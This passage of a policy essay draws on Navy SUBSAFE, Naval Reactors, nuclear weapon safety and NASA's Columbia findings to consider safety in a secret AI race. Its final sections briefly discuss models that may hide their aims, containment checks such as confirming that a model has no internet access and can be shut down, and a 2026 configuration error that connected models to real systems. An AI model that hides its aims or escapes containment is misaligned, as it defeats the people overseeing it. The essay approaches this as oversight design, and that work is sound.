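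Smaller failures are easier to hide. In 2007 the Navy disclosed that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped checks on their reactor's water and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on exams at a reactor training site, where the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. The Navy made both cases public, but the second suggests that a program can collect thousands of honest reports about small faults, such as loose wires, and still miss organized cheating.

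### SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction of the accident. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. A shipyard had tested 145 of them and found 14 percent substandard, which implied more than 400 substandard joints in all. At least one joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. Ice probably blocked the air lines that should have emptied its ballast tanks and brought it to the surface.

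So the Navy can truthfully say that it has had no reactor accident, even though a reactor shutdown probably contributed to 129 deaths.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program with only two aims, to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in. Other offices handle fire, weapons and reactors. The Navy marks every part that matters to SUBSAFE's aims on a set of drawings, so a welder can check whether the strict rules apply to a particular pipe.

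SUBSAFE also requires signed records of each weld, test and part, which it calls objective quality evidence. The Navy won't certify work without these records, however good the work is or whoever did it. This makes it harder for a respected engineer to approve something without evidence, but the records are only as reliable as the people who sign them. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarines, though no hull is known to have failed as a result.

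The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot relax SUBSAFE's technical rules. A separate technical authority sets them and approves any exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. The technical authority and the safety office must both approve the evidence before a senior official certifies the submarine for sea trials.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better submarines account for part of the improvement, since losses had already become rarer after the Second World War. But even at half the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about ten since 1963. SUBSAFE's narrow scope leaves out other dangers, including fire. In 2012 a shipyard worker set a fire that damaged the submarine Miami so badly that the Navy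 scrapped it.

SUBSAFE nearly deteriorated as NASA's safety program did. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that staff had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat firm standards as goals. The Navy set up the independent audit office in 1985, before the Challenger accident gave the reviews more urgency. SUBSAFE staff now listen every year to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

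### NASA's comparison with the Navy

NASA published the first results of its study of these programs six weeks before it lost Columbia (NASA, 2002). It noted that the Navy set safety requirements it could meet and rarely waived them, and that an office outside program management checked compliance. In the second volume, NASA admitted that it wrote its own requirements more like goals and expected its projects to need waivers. Waiving a rule nobody can meet is sensible, but once waivers are routine, a dangerous one no longer stands out.

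The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA with three organizations that had managed high risks successfully: Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE, and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets before launch. At NASA, the board found safety staff who often accepted serious risks without adequate analysis, not the vigorous safety organization it had expected.

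The two Navy programs organize safety differently. SUBSAFE separates its auditors from its managers, while Naval Reactors deliberately spreads responsibility for safety among its engineers. But in both, the people who decide technical questions have the expertise to do so, and they can't easily trade safety for an earlier delivery date.

Naval Reactors had also learned more from the Challenger accident than NASA had. Between 1996 and 2003, one of its laboratories taught a three-hour seminar on the accident to more than 5,000 people, drawing partly on Diane Vaughan's book. NASA had no comparable compulsory course for its own managers. The Navy could teach the seminar only because a public inquiry had examined NASA's failure. A secret AI project could study other people's accidents in the same way, but outsiders would be able to learn little from its own.

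### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The history of nuclear weapons is less reassuring. No American weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, but for years the government kept weapons in service that some of its own engineers thought unsafe.

In a typical nuclear weapon, high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium. The explosive must detonate with precise timing to squeeze the core evenly. A fire or crash would usually set it off at a single point, which should keep the core from being squeezed evenly. A weapon is "one-point safe" if the chance that such an accident releases nuclear energy equal to more than four pounds of TNT is below one in a million. Designers could not assume that a weapon was one-point safe. In a 1957 safety test in Nevada, one device released energy equal to about 500 tons of TNT.

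One-point safety does not help if the weapon's own electrical system fires the detonators correctly. That nearly happened on January 24, 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One went through most of its arming steps as it came down by parachute. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that a short circuit during the breakup could plausibly have bypassed it. His assessment became public in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it.

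In the early 1970s Sandia's engineers developed a better design, which puts the parts that fire the detonators behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can get in only through two "strong links", tough switches that close only after receiving a specific pattern of signals, which a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier is a "weak link", a part the weapon needs to explode, such as a capacitor that fails at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link fails before the strong links do, so the bomb becomes a dud.

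### Robert Peurifoy's campaign

Robert Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973 and spent much of his remaining career trying to get older weapons fixed or retired. Schlosser tells the story in *Command and Control* (2013). Peurifoy prompted the warning that Glenn Fowler sent to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The first bomb with strong and weak links entered service in 1977, but the Air Force was reluctant to spend money on old weapons when it could buy new ones. Some officers also worried that extra safety devices would stop a bomb from working in a war.

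Peurifoy had expertise, evidence and a senior job, but he still needed about 16 years to prevail. Because the details were secret, he could not appeal to the people who lived near the bombers. The deadlock ended only in 1990, when the laboratories' directors went to Congress and the Drell panel then backed their concerns.

The Navy's reactor engineers could argue for safety more easily than engineers working on nuclear bombs could. A reactor that fails leaves the Navy without a submarine, so even admirals who care only about fighting want it to be safe. Making a bomb safer, however, might make it less reliable. Since both programs were secret, this difference explains their safety records at least as well as secrecy does.

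### Sagan's argument

The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that a long run without disaster meant nuclear weapons were under control. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he uses their history to test two theories. High reliability theory holds that good design, training, backups and learning can make a dangerous technology very safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems where one failure quickly causes others.

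Sagan found many near misses that fit Perrow's theory. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters because they thought a war had started. An officer stopped them on the runway.

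Backups can also create new dangers. In January 1968 a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near an American base at Thule, Greenland. The crew's job was to watch the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders would know if an attack had destroyed it. If the plane had crashed into the radar, commanders could have mistaken the accident for an attack.

Sagan also argues that military discipline, which high reliability theorists admire, can encourage secrecy and excessive loyalty, and that organizations tend to explain away near misses. Schlosser's research supports this. The Pentagon's public list had 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, while a secret Sandia study found that at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in significant incidents by 1968. Many of those incidents were minor, so the counts are consistent, but only the Sandia study would have helped an engineer find a pattern.

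A defender of the military can fairly reply that the officer on the runway and the switch at Goldsboro were safeguards that worked. The Columbia board drew on both theories and thought neither fully explained the shuttle accident. Under Perrow's theory, the Navy may have succeeded partly because its reactors are inherently stable and give operators time to respond, whereas a fault on a shuttle could destroy it within seconds.

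### Conditions a race to build AI would lack

Other governments and services have run military reactors with much worse results than Naval Reactors. An accident at a US Army reactor in Idaho killed three servicemen in January 1961. That July, the reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight men died of radiation exposure within weeks. In 1985 an explosion during the refueling of another Soviet submarine killed ten. The record of Naval Reactors therefore shows that a secret program can be safe, but it is a poor guide to how safe the average one will be.

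The American naval reactor program used a stable technology. After trying a reactor cooled by liquid metal in one submarine, Rickover chose pressurized water for every later ship, so lessons from one design usually applied to the next. A frontier AI lab, by contrast, can release several models a year, and a new training method may produce faults that no earlier model had.

Naval engineers could also measure failures such as a leaking pipe, and engineers at Sandia could heat a capacitor until it broke. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model is hiding its aims. An AI project could require signed evidence for every safety claim, and its staff might still not know what evidence would be enough.

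The effect of time pressure is harder to judge, because Rickover was in a hurry too. His first submarine went to sea less than seven years after the program began. But he built a full-sized reactor on land first, and after Thresher sank, the Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive. The leaders of an AI project racing China might refuse to restrict their best model for months after an accident while investigators worked out what had gone wrong.

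Rickover also had protectors in Congress. The Navy twice passed him over for promotion in the early 1950s, and he would have had to retire if senators had not intervened. His successors have kept that support. Houston (2024), the current director, credited it for the fleet's continued safe operation when he asked senators for $2.12 billion. No official responsible for AI safety has a comparable budget, a fixed eight-year term or such reliable support in Congress. Lawmakers could provide all three before a project began, and this backing is the condition a government could most easily reproduce.

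SUBSAFE's methods would be easiest to copy for a narrow task such as containment. Before each risky test, one person could sign a record showing that the model cannot reach the internet, and an independent office could check that staff can shut the model down. These checks would probably have caught the configuration error that connected Anthropic's models to real computer systems in 2026, although they would not have shown what the models would do with that access.
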